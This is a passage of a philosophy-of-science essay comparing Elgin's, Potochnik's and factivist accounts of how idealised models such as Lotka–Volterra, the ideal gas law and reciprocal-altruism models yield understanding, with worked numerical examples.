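Harvesting both species leaves more prey than before. The average number of prey is the number the predators need to hold steady, and when people are killing predators, those that remain need more food to keep their numbers up. Volterra explained the wartime catches by applying this in reverse: with less fishing, the balance moved back towards the predators.

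Interpreting the model then requires some selection. A biologist can impute to real fish the effect of harvesting and the way the two populations rise and fall together, with the predators peaking after the prey. She should ignore the fractions of animals, the cycles that repeat exactly for ever, the prey's unlimited food, and the insatiable predators, each of which eats twice as much whenever there are twice as many prey. The figures 25 and 10 don't describe any real sea, because they come from values chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

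The model also leaves out how a particular species hunts or breeds. The philosopher Michael Strevens regards it as a mere schema, incomplete until someone describes the mechanism. Elgin disagrees, because cheetahs and gazelles follow the same pattern as starfish and molluscs through different mechanisms, and separate detailed accounts of each pair would hide the shared pattern. She has a good case, at least for animals that do follow the pattern. She also applies the model to predatory lenders and needy borrowers, provided that they satisfy its formal constraints. This condition is demanding, because in the equations prey multiply exponentially without predators, and we would need evidence that needy borrowers do the same without lenders.

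It isn't always obvious which features of a model to impute. One check is to replace a false assumption with a more realistic one and see what changes. Suppose there is only enough food for 100 thousand prey, so that their growth term becomes αx(1 − x/100). The cycles now die away, and the numbers settle at 25 thousand prey and 7.5 thousand predators. With harvesting they settle at 30 thousand and 6 thousand. The endless cycles depended on the assumption of unlimited food, but harvesting still increases the prey and reduces the predators. The three steps don't include this check, so the biologist has to get it from the rest of her network.

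Elgin says that if calculations with PV = nRT hold up for a real gas, we have reason to think that the forces between its molecules play no significant part. But the law can also succeed because two errors cancel. For one mole of carbon dioxide in the half-litre container at 1,000 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 166 bar and the van der Waals equation gives about 167. Yet in the van der Waals calculation, the attraction between molecules lowers the pressure by nearly 15 bar, and their size raises it by slightly more. A physicist who concluded that attraction hardly mattered in this gas would be wrong. Elgin's inference gives her a reason for that conclusion, but she would need to vary the temperature or the volume before relying on it.

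### Do models have the features they exemplify?

A paint card is itself green, but a pair of equations contains no fish, which raises the question of what features it could share with the Adriatic. Elgin allows models to exemplify abstract features and relations as well as visible ones, and this works well for the predator-prey model. The quantity x in the model has an average that rises under harvesting, and the same may be true of the number of prey in the sea. The model and the sea share this feature as long as it is described loosely, since the exact curve that x follows belongs only to the model.

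The Hardy–Weinberg model in population genetics is more difficult. Suppose that 60% of the copies of a gene in a population are variant A and 40% are variant a. If mating is random and there is no selection, migration, mutation or chance fluctuation, 36% of the next generation will have two copies of A, 48% will have one of each, and 16% will have two copies of a. Real populations are subject to at least some of these influences, so they may not have those proportions.

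In *Understanding Realism*, Rice argues that inaccurate models are compatible with a realist view of science. He thinks they are valuable because they give us true information about what would happen if things were different, and he doubts that exemplification links them to their targets. Elgin objects that such information can be correct but useless. We learn nothing about how pigs move from "If pigs had wings, they could fly." In the Hardy–Weinberg case, she says, what biologists project onto a real population is not the proportions themselves but the contribution that one factor, the reshuffling of genes in reproduction, makes to the overall distribution.

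This helps when scientists can separate the factors, but they can't always do so. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the predators' effect on the prey is βxy, which depends on the number of prey, so the predators do not make a fixed contribution that a simpler model could represent separately.

Spherical molecules are another difficult case. Elgin says we construe real gas molecules as "in effect, spheres with distortions". But a carbon dioxide molecule is three atoms in a straight line. It resembles a sphere in that its orientation makes little difference to the pressure of a thin gas, but this does not make it round. Elgin could say that such a molecule is a sphere metaphorically, as an indiscriminately enthusiastic person can be a golden retriever. The model would then be literally spherical and the molecule only metaphorically so, whereas the paint card and the wall are both literally green.

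Frigg and Nguyen's remedy is to say that a model comes with a key, often an unwritten one, for converting its features into features of the target. If two towns are three centimetres apart on a map, anyone who knows the scale may take the towns to be three kilometres apart. The towns don't need to have the feature that the map exemplifies. Elgin replies that models sometimes reveal things nobody expected, so using a model must involve more than knowing how to use a key. That is true, but it is compatible with having a key. A traveller who knows the scale of a map can still be surprised by how far apart two towns are. Volterra's result is surprising in the same way, although interpreting a higher average x as more fish takes no ingenuity. Elgin could adopt the key and keep most of her account, but she would have to admit that model and target often do not share the feature in question.

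### Astrology and the tether to fact

If networks justify their parts, a coherent but false system might justify its parts too. Astrologers can support a claim about someone's temperament with claims about Saturn, and those with claims about other planets. Elgin agrees that astrology's claims support one another, but she rejects astrology because its predictions are either too vague to test or fail when tested. Astrologers make claims about the world, so their system has to be tested against observations.

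Elgin argues that a few observations can outweigh a large and well-connected system such as astrology because observation has a good record. People have learnt that what they see in good light usually fits with what they and others observe later, and that premonitions usually don't. They have also learnt when to distrust their eyes, for example if they are colour-blind. The authority of observation comes from this record and from what we know about how perception works, so the network itself gives us grounds for letting an observation overturn part of it. Similarly, a novel such as *Middlemarch* can be more coherent than any witness statement without being credible, because the best explanation of its coherence is George Eliot's skill.

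Elgin can also explain what is wrong with a false story without first establishing the truth. In 1989 the New York police got teenagers, later known as the Central Park Five, to confess to an attack they had not committed. Lisa Warenski argues that Elgin's theory cannot explain what went wrong when the courts convicted them. Elgin replies that the confessions were coerced and contradicted one another, and that the defendants could not have got from one crime scene to the other in the time available. The case against them was therefore unreasonable given the evidence at the time, even for someone who did not know who was guilty.

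Carter and Gordon raise a related objection to views on which understanding does not require truth. Suppose one person says that a friend understands quantum mechanics, and another disagrees, thinking that the friend learnt it from sham books. Both will treat the facts about quantum mechanics as relevant to who is right, which is hard to explain if understanding does not depend on facts. Elgin has an answer, because her account requires a sensitivity to the facts that *Understanding and The Facts* (Elgin 2007) describes as "sufficient but not slavish". She uses the word "tether" for the connection between an account and the facts it bears on. The friend's beliefs may be coherent, but they would fail a comparison with experiments.

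The tether applies to the network as a whole. The claim that a population is infinite is false, as counting its members would show, so biologists instead test the consequences of the theory that contains the claim. If those consequences are wrong, that counts against both the theory and the idealisation.

This is enough to exclude astrology as people practise it. An astrology whose practitioners revised it whenever a prediction failed would be harder to exclude. Youth ice hockey in Canada groups children by calendar year, so those born in January and February are the oldest in their group, and they are over-represented among elite players. An astrologer who noticed this could correctly predict that people born under Aquarius will do well at hockey. The prediction is precise enough to test, and it succeeds, even though the stars don't affect how well people play.

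Elgin can still reject this astrology, because a network must be at least as reasonable as any available alternative. The age-group explanation is better. It also accounts for English football, where age groups have traditionally run from September and the advantage goes to children born in the autumn. But this defence depends on someone having thought of the alternative. If nobody had, the astrologers' network might have been the best one available.

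Elgin accepts that being the best available cannot be sufficient for acceptability. She says that the oracle at Delphi would not have given anyone an understanding of the future just by predicting it better than competing oracles did. She therefore allows that acceptability needs a minimum threshold, but does not say where it should lie. In her 2005 article she set a stricter condition, that coherence justifies a system only when the best explanation of the coherence is that the system is at least roughly true. This condition would exclude the oracle, and also the hockey astrology once someone found a better explanation of its success. The condition is harder to reconcile with her later view that some acceptable models are not even approximately true, unless a network can be roughly true as a whole while important parts of it are not.

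Elgin does not want to exclude every false theory. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, notes that her case rests partly on how false theories can contribute to the growth of scientific understanding. Copernicus thought that the earth moved round the sun in a circle. Elgin points out that circular motion was a strong commitment of the astronomy he inherited, so we can't easily dismiss it as a minor slip. Yet Copernicus understood the earth's motion better than astronomers who thought it stood still, and the obvious reason is that the earth does go round the sun. The imagined astrologers have also found a real regularity, in the birthdays of hockey players, but they are wrong about what produces it.

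We judge how much Copernicus and the astrologers understood by asking which parts of their accounts were right. Elgin can agree, since she has never held that truth is irrelevant to understanding. But she then relies heavily on her requirement that a network be grounded in fact to separate understanding from well-organised error, and she explains that requirement less fully than she explains reflective equilibrium. Exemplification partly clarifies the requirement for models, because we can look for a feature that the model and the world share. Whether they share it is a factual question, and a community can follow all its own rules and still get the answer wrong.

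## Potochnik's account: grasping causal patterns

On Elgin's account, a model can share almost any kind of feature with the thing it represents, but Potochnik is interested in one kind, which she calls a causal pattern. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, Potochnik (2017) starts from the idea that the world's causes are too complex for people to keep track of. Every event has causes that stretch back indefinitely, and several act at once and often affect one another, as predators and prey do. People can still learn and use simple patterns, such as the fact that a sealed gas presses harder on its container when it gets hotter. Scientists therefore simplify the parts of a situation they are not asking about, so that they can see the rest more clearly.

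She describes idealisation in science as "rampant and unchecked". Mapping Ignorance's *Misunderstanding idealization, truth, and understanding (1)* explains that "rampant" means idealisations occur throughout the best scientific work and stand in even for important causes, while "unchecked" means scientists make little effort to remove or control them. The reviewer objects to both words. Potochnik's definition of idealisation is broad enough to cover rough approximations and provisional guesses as well as deliberate distortions, so calling it rampant may just repeat the commonplace that scientific laws are not strictly true. The reviewer adds that scientists do check their idealisations, by constantly criticising one another's assumptions.

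The complaint about "unchecked" is fair if the word suggests carelessness. Still, scientists often know how to remove an idealisation and choose to keep it, and the reviewer accepts this milder claim. It is harder to settle how common idealisations are. In *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, a review of the book, Currie notes that some of the book's examples look more like omissions than idealisations. A model that treats a sexual species as asexual describes the animals falsely, but one that gives a trait the same effect on every animal's reproduction may only be using an average and leaving out the variation.

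The distinction matters because Potochnik thinks that idealisations represent a system as if it were other than it is, rather than just leaving things out. Danne (2018), in *Idealizations in Science and Interventionist Causation*, describes one of Potochnik's examples, a rail map that shows San Francisco's stations evenly spaced along a straight line. The map gives the stations false positions, but passengers find it useful because the real distances make no difference to counting stops.

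### Causal patterns and their scope

Potochnik takes her idea of a cause from the philosopher James Woodward, whose *Making Things Happen* (2003) explains causation in terms of interventions. An intervention changes one factor and can affect the outcome only through that factor. Low barometer readings regularly come before storms, but pushing the needle down by hand would not bring a storm, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. Heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, so temperature is a cause of pressure.

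A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another. It has a scope, which Potochnik defines as the range of circumstances in which the causal relationship holds, and it may have exceptions even within that range. The scope of PV = nRT, for example, excludes high pressures and low temperatures, and small exceptions occur everywhere within it.

Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, uses a cup of coffee to show why scope matters. The coffee on her desk is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because her office is at 70 degrees and the cup has been there for hours. A fuller explanation would start with eight ounces of coffee at 170 degrees, four hours earlier, and work out how fast it lost heat by evaporation, conduction, convection and radiation. That explanation contains more about this cup, but the short one makes it easier to see what could have been different.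 A warmer office would have meant warmer coffee, but cold tea would have ended up at the same temperature.

Potochnik concludes that the short explanation is sometimes the better one. In the book, as Danne reports, she goes further and argues that someone who knew the arrangement of all matter and every law of physics would still lack the scope needed to explain anything. That seems too strong, since that person could calculate what would happen to a cup of tea. But they would still have to work out the pattern, because a complete list of facts about one cup does not show it.

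Danne objects that Woodward's theory gives the wrong answer in some cases. In one, taken from Eric Hiddleston, someone who fears a poison attack swallows an antidote and survives, but nobody had released any poison. Danne says the theory still counts the antidote as a cause of the survival. Whatever Woodward should say, Potochnik could reply that antidotes prevent deaths among people who have taken poison, and that this person's survival falls outside the scope of that pattern.

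Some regularities that scientists discover are not causal. Morgan's review of the book, also titled *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, gives an example from the study of viruses. According to the Caspar–Klug theory, the protein shell of a spherical virus has 60T subunits, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers. The shell can therefore have 60 or 180 subunits but not 120. The reason is geometrical and involves no process or sequence of events. Potochnik accepts that science includes such results, and says that causal patterns matter to scientists because they help people to understand and influence the world. Her account is therefore best taken as covering causal explanation, which is a large part of science but not all of it.

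### Three conditions for understanding

According to Potochnik, a person understands a phenomenon scientifically when:

1. she grasps a causal pattern, which includes knowing roughly where it holds;
2. the phenomenon embodies the pattern;
3. the pattern is the one her question is about.

The phenomenon has to embody the pattern because people can grasp a pattern and still apply it to something that does not fit it. Potochnik adds the condition about the person's question because every phenomenon embodies many patterns. Her example is a can of hairspray left in a car on a hot day. The pressure in the can rises with the temperature, as PV = nRT describes. The car also embodies the greenhouse effect, since sunlight enters through the windows more easily than infrared radiation from the warm seats gets out. Someone who asks why the can burst needs the pattern about pressure, and someone who asks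 why the car became hotter than the street needs the one about radiation.

In most hairspray cans the propellant is partly liquid, and heat turns some of the liquid into gas, so the amount of gas rises with the temperature. If the propellant is butane, warming the can from 300 to 330 kelvin more than doubles the pressure, from about 2.6 to 5.9 bar. With a fixed amount of gas, the pressure would rise by only a tenth. Someone who explained the burst can by applying PV = nRT to a fixed amount of gas would be right that heat raised the pressure but would miss most of the reason. Whether a phenomenon embodies a pattern is a question of fact, and people can get it wrong even in a simple case.

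In *Truth and Reality*, Potochnik says that a phenomenon embodies a causal pattern only if the causal claim is approximately true of it, although the claim may cover only one of the causes at work. The pattern must also account for the feature that the person asked about, and it can explain only features that conform to it. So PV = nRT could explain the rise in pressure in the half-litre of carbon dioxide but not the pressure itself, which departs from the pattern.

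In her paper on adequate explanations, she states a similar requirement in terms of probability. Her first version of it is

Pr(E | C_expl) ≈ Pr(E | C)

where E is the event, C is its full causal history and C_expl is the causal information in the explanation. The explanation has to make the event about as probable as the full history made it. She imagines a girl called Laura who has a gene variant that makes people more likely to start smoking under stress. Suppose, for illustration, that Laura's whole history gave her a 60% chance of starting, but that knowing only about the variant would put the chance at 20%. The variant is one of the causes, but it does not adequately explain why she started. An adequate explanation might also have to mention her age, her troubled home life and the stress she was under.

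Nobody knows the full causal history of a real event, so the formula is more a standard to aim at than a test anyone could carry out. It does limit the role of researchers' interests. A geneticist may choose to study only the gene variant, but her interest in it doesn't make it a sufficient explanation of Laura's smoking.

### Food sharing among vampire bats

One of the longer examples in the 2017 book is about vampire bats, which live on blood. A bat that fails to feed for two or three nights in a row may starve, and bats that have fed sometimes regurgitate blood for hungry companions. This is puzzling because natural selection should favour a bat that accepts meals and never gives any. Biologists have proposed that bats feed their relatives, who carry many of the same genes (kin selection), or that they feed others who will later feed them (reciprocal altruism).

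As Danne explains, biologists model reciprocal altruism with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does, although both do better if both help than if both refuse. In the model, bats meet in pairs. Receiving a meal brings a benefit b, giving one has a cost c, and after each meeting the same two bats meet again with probability w. A reciprocator gives at the first meeting and then does whatever its partner did at the previous one, while a cheat never gives.

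When two reciprocators meet, each gains b − c every time, so each can expect a total of

(b − c)(1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − w)

A cheat that meets a reciprocator gains b once and nothing afterwards. If nearly all the bats are reciprocators, a cheat almost always meets one, so reciprocity resists cheating when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

which simplifies to w > c/b. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. Two reciprocators can expect ten meetings and earn 20 each, while a cheat facing a reciprocator earns 3. A subtler cheat, which refuses and gives by turns, earns about 11. If w were only 0.2, which is below c/b, two reciprocators would earn 2.5 each and the simple cheat would still earn 3, so cheating would spread.

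The model contains several idealisations. Its bats reproduce asexually, so each strategy passes unchanged from parent to offspring, and the population is infinite, so chance does not affect which strategy spreads. Real bats reproduce sexually, live in finite groups and have several partners. The simplifications make it easy to see how the success of reciprocity depends on how much the donor loses by giving a meal, how much the recipient gains and how likely they are to meet again. The same pattern may occur in any species whose members meet repeatedly and can refuse to help.

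In the model, a population of cheats is also stable, because a lone reciprocator would lose a meal to every bat it met and get nothing back. The inequality therefore helps to explain how reciprocity lasts once it is common, but not how it began.

Biologists have to observe real bats to learn whether they embody the pattern. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, Wilkinson (1984) found that sharing among wild bats in Costa Rica depended independently on how closely two bats were related and how much time they spent together. He also estimated that a meal adds more time before starvation for a hungry bat than it takes away from a well-fed donor, which fits the assumption that b is larger than c. In captivity, unrelated bats fed one another.

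Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, made a more direct comparison. They withheld food from 20 captive bats, one at a time, on 48 days over two years, and recorded which bats fed them. The amount of food one bat had received from another was the best predictor of how much it gave in return, and was 8.5 times as important as relatedness. About 64% of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if kinship made no difference. Donors also started the sharing more often than recipients did, which counts against the idea that hungry bats get food by pestering others.

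These results are good evidence that the bats exchange food, but weaker evidence for the causal pattern in the model. The model requires a bat to stop giving when its partner stops, and a correlation between food given and food received doesn't show that this happens. Bats that shared food also groomed each other, so they may form lasting bonds in which one refusal makes little difference. Researchers could test for the pattern with an intervention, in Woodward's sense, by preventing one bat from giving and seeing whether its partners then gave it less.

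The bats may also embody more than one pattern. Wilkinson's wild bats shared more food with relatives, as kin selection predicts, and with familiar companions. On Potochnik's account these explanations need not compete, because a bat that feeds its sister may benefit both from their shared genes and from meals the sister later gives in return. A biologist can study either pattern while idealising away the other.

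### What scientists know and what they understand

Potochnik claims that understanding, not truth, is the ultimate epistemic aim of science. She means that when the two conflict, understanding takes priority, even over truths that are relevant to the question. Often they do not conflict. The true answer that snakes descend from lizards, for example, can be enough to explain why some snakes have traces of leg bones. She also recognises other aims, such as prediction and policy advice, and a model that serves one aim may serve another badly. A set of climate models with differing assumptions might be useful for prediction without making climate change easier to understand.

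Mapping Ignorance's *Misunderstanding idealization, truth, and understanding (& 2)* (2024) argues that trade-offs like these do not show that truth is unimportant. A research team that chooses a cheap calculator over a more accurate, expensive one still cares about getting its sums right. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the use of idealisations that science does not aim at truth. It is less effective against the claim that understanding takes priority, because truth can matter and still usually give way to understanding.

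A second argument in the same article is harder for Potochnik to answer. Astronomers once had a short list of kinds of object in the sky and a simple account of how they were connected. They now have a long list and a much messier account, but none would give up what they have learnt to get the simplicity back. Here truth seems to have taken priority over understanding. Potochnik could say that the older picture gave people only a feeling of understanding, because the sky did not embody the patterns that picture described. That may be right where the older picture was mistaken, but astronomers also record thousands of new objects without knowing of any pattern they fit. They seem to be collecting truths for their own sake or in the hope of understanding them later. Potochnik's claim that understanding takes priority is more convincing for explanatory models than for science as a whole.

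Potochnik holds that science produces knowledge, but she separates what scientists know from what they understand. If someone squeezes a balloon to half its volume and the pressure doubles, a person can use PV = nRT to understand why. She cannot know that the equation is true of the balloon, because it is not strictly true, but she can know that the balloon embodies the pattern the equation describes. Scientists therefore understand phenomena through their knowledge of causal patterns. Potochnik quotes a sentence from the book: "truths of causal patterns are by and large partial untruths about phenomena".

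The philosopher Christopher Pincock worries that this makes knowledge depend too much on what researchers care about. If one group finds a pattern because it suits the group's questions, others may be unable to rely on it. Potochnik, in *Different Ways to be a Realist*, answers that patterns exist regardless of anyone's interests, and that interests determine only whether a pattern explains what a particular group wants to know.

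Her example of Harris's sparrows, from the paper on adequate explanations, illustrates the answer. Each flock contains dark and pale birds. Dark birds win food but risk injury from other dark birds, while pale birds get less food and stay out of fights. One biologist explains the mixture by showing that both kinds do equally well at a certain ratio. Another wants to know how genes and environment together make a bird's feathers dark or pale. If both biologists are right about their patterns, the second can accept all the first's findings and still lack the explanation she wants.

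### Truths about patterns, and particular histories

Currie objects that if scientists know truths about patterns, then perhaps they are aiming at truth. The example is the Komodo dragon, a lizard that can weigh 70 kilograms and lives on a few Indonesian islands. In 2001 Burness, Diamond and Flannery compared the largest animals on different islands and continents. They found that maximum size depended on land area, whether the animal ate plants or meat, and whether it was warm-blooded. The island of Flores could support a warm-blooded top predator of only about 5 kilograms. A cold-blooded animal needs much less food, so a far larger lizard can survive there.

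They state that animals with larger home ranges live at lower densities. This may be only roughly right when applied to one population on one island. Currie says it is simply true of the pattern, and that scientists state such generalisations boldly and hedge when they apply them to cases. He thinks science aims at truths about causal patterns, and understanding is largely the practical skill of applying those truths.

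Potochnik agrees that idealised representations can be true of patterns. But she replies, as part of a wider case against veritism, that scientists are explaining phenomena, and that the assumptions of these representations can be false of the phenomena. For example, no real gas consists of points, even if real gases share a pattern with an imaginary gas that does. This is a reasonable defence of her view of explanation, but it does not show that truth is a secondary aim, because on her own account scientists come to understand phenomena by learning truths about patterns.

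Currie also argues that some good explanations do not depend on a general pattern. Fossils suggest that Komodo dragons are survivors of a group of giant lizards that once lived in Australia. A full history would describe how the lizards spread, how the islands changed, which other animals died out, and why the dragons did not. It would include many causal patterns, but it would hold together because it follows one line of descent. It would explain how this particular animal came to be where it is, even if nothing else had a similar history.

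In the book, Potochnik calls explanations that combine many causes "integrated", and treats them as describing very specific patterns. She expects scientists to pursue them only in special circumstances, because they take a lot of work and apply to few cases. Currie replies that such explanations are common, and that a detailed history is no worse as an explanation for being about one case. In *Truth and Reality*, Potochnik allows that scientists can know some facts about individual events, such as that life on earth evolved from one or a few common ancestors. But this concerns knowledge, and her conditions for understanding still require a causal pattern. She could count a unique history as a pattern with only one instance, but then every causal story would describe a pattern and the word would lose most of its meaning. It would be better to accept that histories can provide understanding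 in another way.

### How far a phenomenon may deviate

A real phenomenon never fits a simple pattern exactly, so Potochnik has to say how far it can deviate and still embody the pattern. Morgan asks what it could mean to discover a real pattern that is not true of the phenomena, and suggests that a phenomenon might be a pattern plus deviations from that pattern. Potochnik draws here on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who illustrated the idea with printed rows of dots that form black and white bars. If one dot in ten has the wrong colour, the bars are still there and we can count the errors. The bars disappear by the time half the dots are wrong at random, but there is no exact point at which this happens.

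Potochnik says only that the pattern must occur "at some level of fidelity", but her account allows a more helpful answer. The level required depends on the question, as it did for the half-litre of carbon dioxide. It also depends on the facts, since an infinite population stops being a useful assumption once chance has affected a trait so much that the model no longer yields the outcome. Borderline cases remain, as they do for any requirement of approximate truth.

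A close fit can also be misleading. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues assumed too readily that natural selection had shaped every trait for some purpose. Some traits, which they called spandrels, are side effects of how the rest of the body is built. Morgan argues that a biologist who models a spandrel as the best solution to some problem in the animal's life misunderstands the trait, rather than gaining a different kind of understanding. Potochnik interprets such models as showing what selection contributes while sacrificing accuracy about other causes, and says that the problem arises when people mistake the idealisation for reality.

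Her second condition supports a stronger reply. If selection did not shape the trait, the trait does not embody the pattern, however closely it matches the model's prediction. But biologists then have to find out whether selection did shape it, and Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists often assumed this without checking. Likewise, even if the vampire bats returned meals exactly as the model predicts, reciprocity would not explain the sharing if the bats would have gone on feeding partners that gave them nothing.

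## The view that understanding requires truth

If understanding requires truth, it is easy to say what was wrong with explaining combustion by phlogiston, or with blaming an arsonist for an electrical fire. Both explanations were fluent, and the first was even useful, but they were false. Idealised explanations are harder to account for, because they contain falsehoods and scientists rightly admire them. Philosophers who want to keep the truth requirement have to show that these falsehoods are not among the things a scientist understands. They also have to say what purpose the falsehoods serve, and they disagree about this.

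### Flagging what makes no difference

Strevens holds that an explanation should pick out the difference-makers, the factors whose presence or value affects whether or how the outcome occurs. To understand the outcome, a person must be able to tell these factors from the ones that don't matter. A scientist can convey that a factor doesn't matter by giving it a conspicuously false value, such as zero or infinity. Strevens concludes that we should take the idealisation as a flag for the true claim that the factor makes no difference. In a passage that *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes, he calls the distorted factors "explanatory irrelevancies".

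On Strevens's account, physicists who assume that the carbon dioxide molecules in the 25-litre container exert no forces on each other are conveying that such forces make no difference to the pressure. For most purposes that is true, because the gas is so thin. An explanation that included the forces would be more detailed, but readers might wrongly suppose that they mattered. Strevens can therefore explain why physicists keep the idealisation even though they have more accurate equations, while still holding that understanding requires truth.

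It can be hard, though, to separate one false assumption from the rest of a model. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, set out a standard derivation of the ideal gas law. It begins with the partition function Z, a sum over all the states the gas can be in, in which states of higher energy E count for less:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. If the N molecules do not interact, each one contributes the same factor, proportional to the volume V, wherever the others are. The sum then becomes

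Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ

where f(T) depends only on the temperature. The pressure is kT multiplied by the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with volume. That rate is N/V, so

PV = NkT

which is the ideal gas law, because Nk equals nR.

The assumption of no forces shapes the whole calculation, since it allows the sum to split into one factor per molecule. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models cannot be divided into accurate parts about what matters and inaccurate parts about what doesn't. Strevens has a good reply in this case. Physicists can also do the longer derivation, with forces included, and at low density it gives almost the same result. So an assumption can shape an entire calculation and still concern something that makes no difference to the outcome. But the reply depends on somebody having done that derivation.

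Flagging works worst for idealisations that scientists use as a baseline. A biologist who wants to know how much migration has changed a population may first work out what would have happened without any. She sets migration to zero because she suspects it matters. Economists make similar use of a theorem that Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller published in 1958. It states that in a perfect financial market, with no taxes or other transaction costs, a firm's value does not depend on how much of its money it has borrowed.

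Suppose a firm earns £10 million a year indefinitely and investors will pay ten times its annual earnings. Without taxes, it is worth £100 million, however it raises its money. Now add a 20% tax on the profits left after the firm pays interest. With no debt, the firm keeps £8 million a year and is worth £80 million. With £50 million of permanent debt, the tax it saves adds £10 million, for a total of £90 million. By comparing the cases with and without tax, economists can see that tax is one reason why borrowing affects a firm's value. If the assumption of no taxes were a flag, it would mean that taxes make no difference, but economists learn from the comparison that they do.

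Strevens could answer that the theorem doesn't explain any real firm's value and serves only as one side of a comparison. That may be right, but then flagging accounts for only some of the idealisations that help people understand.

### Helping us reach the explanation

Insa Lawler thinks understanding is factive, but she agrees with Elgin that scientific falsehoods can help "by virtue of being the very falsehoods they are" (Lawler 2019, *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*). She separates the question of how a falsehood is related to the phenomenon from the question of whether it is part of the content of anyone's understanding, which people tend to conflate. Scientists might need a particular falsehood to understand something without that falsehood being part of what they understand.

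According to Lawler's extraction view, scientists who work with a false assumption extract truths from the model, and only those truths enter the content of their understanding. She also rejects the compromise that allows falsehoods in that content if they are peripheral. Christopher Pincock defends a similar position about explanation. As Potochnik reports it, he holds that a genuine explanation consists entirely of true propositions that are suitably related to what they explain, and that idealisations contribute in other ways.

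Suppose a physicist wants to explain why the pressure rose in the half-litre of carbon dioxide after someone heated it from 300 to 330 kelvin. She assumes that the molecules are non-interacting points, derives PV = nRT and calculates a rise of 5.0 bar. She can then extract the truth that the molecules moved faster and struck the walls harder and more often. She can also extract the truth that more heating would have raised the pressure further, and less would have raised it less. She can use these truths to explain the rise without mentioning points. This differs from Pritchard's fire, where taking away the arsonist leaves no explanation.

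She has to be selective, because the van der Waals equation gives a rise of about 5.5 bar from a starting pressure of 40 bar, not 50. She can extract the claim that the pressure rose by roughly 5 bar, but not the claim that it rose by a tenth, since it rose by about a seventh. Lawler deliberately does not specify what kind of truths scientists extract. This lets the view cover many sorts of model, but it doesn't help a scientist decide which results to keep. In practice she would rely on experiments or a more accurate theory.

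The extraction view is least convincing about idealisations that people never stop using. A physicist goes back to PV = nRT, and to the picture of tiny separate particles, whenever she meets a new case. If understanding consists partly of abilities, as Hills thinks, then she seems to use the false model in exercising her understanding as well as in acquiring it. Lawler could reply that the model is like a calculator, which an accountant may need to work out a client's tax but which isn't part of what she understands about tax.

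The comparison fits the equation, which the physicist uses mainly to get numbers. It fits the picture of the particles less well, because she uses that picture to see that faster molecules must mean more pressure. If she listed the truths she has extracted, someone who had only the list might do much worse than she would with the next case. So the extraction view is strongest if we can state what a person understands as a set of propositions, and weaker if grasping is partly a skill in handling the model.

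### Sparing people effort

Khalifa's 2017 book defends a position usually called quasi-factivism, on which understanding requires believing an explanation that is approximately true. Idealisations are aids that help people reach such an explanation. In the half-litre example, "The pressure rose by about 5 bar because the gas got hotter" is close enough to the truth to meet this requirement, even though the idealisation "the molecules are points" is not.

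Together with Emily Sullivan, Khalifa later defended a stronger claim. Most philosophers on either side allow that idealisations have at least instrumental epistemic value, meaning that they are useful as a means to knowing or understanding something. Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the falsehood in an idealisation doesn't need even that. On their view it can be a mere convenience, like a larger font. They argue in three steps:

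1. Downplaying: the idealisation makes a calculation easier, or makes some feature easier to notice.
2. De-idealising: if scientists removed the falsehood, or replaced it with something approximately true, they could still infer everything worth knowing, with more work.
3. Demythologising: the idealisation supplies what is worth knowing only where it agrees with the more accurate version.

For gases, the more accurate version is the virial equation:

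PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The coefficient B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules and C for interactions among three. Physicists can calculate both from the forces between molecules. If every term after the 1 is zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the constants of the van der Waals equation give a B of about −0.103 and a C of about 0.0018, with V in litres.

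| Volume | B/V | C/V² | PV/NkT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | −0.004 | 0.000003 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 litres | −0.206 | 0.007 | 0.80 |

A physicist who starts from this equation doesn't need to pretend that there are no forces. She can see from the first row that they hardly matter in the large container, which is the truth that Strevens thinks the idealisation flags. She can also see from the second row that they matter a good deal in the small container, where the idealisation would have misled her. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the idealisation is right about the large container only because it agrees with the accurate equation there. If a model gave correct results without approximating a more accurate account, they would suspect that its success was an accident of the modelling.

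One objection is that noticing things is valuable in itself, and that without the simple law physicists might never have noticed that the forces don't matter. Sullivan and Khalifa reply that prejudices and illusions are often very noticeable too, so the value of noticing depends on what people notice. They also reject the principle that accepting a claim has epistemic value whenever it makes someone more likely to learn a truth. If some people could recognise that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by imagining the molecules as a community that has banished Einstein, that silly story would be epistemically valuable under this principle. They propose that a claim has instrumental epistemic value if it is approximately true and has consequences worth knowing.

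The Einstein story shows that the first principle is too generous. But the replacement makes approximate truth part of the test, and Elgin and Potochnik dispute that a claim needs approximate truth to have epistemic value. An odd mental block also differs from the difficulty of following billions of interacting molecules, because every human shares that difficulty. We could count an aid as valuable if it would help any human inquirer, which would exclude the banished Einstein but not the ideal gas.

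Sullivan and Khalifa also discuss the philosopher Alisa Bokulich's example of a quantum particle in a stadium-shaped enclosure. An ordinary ball bouncing around inside it could repeat certain closed paths, some shaped like a bow tie or a rectangle. Quantum mechanics predicts that the particle is especially likely to be found near some of these paths, an effect called scarring. But a quantum particle has no path, because it never has a precise position and a precise momentum at the same time. Bokulich argues that explaining scarring with these fictional paths provides more understanding than solving the quantum equations by computer, because the explanation answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

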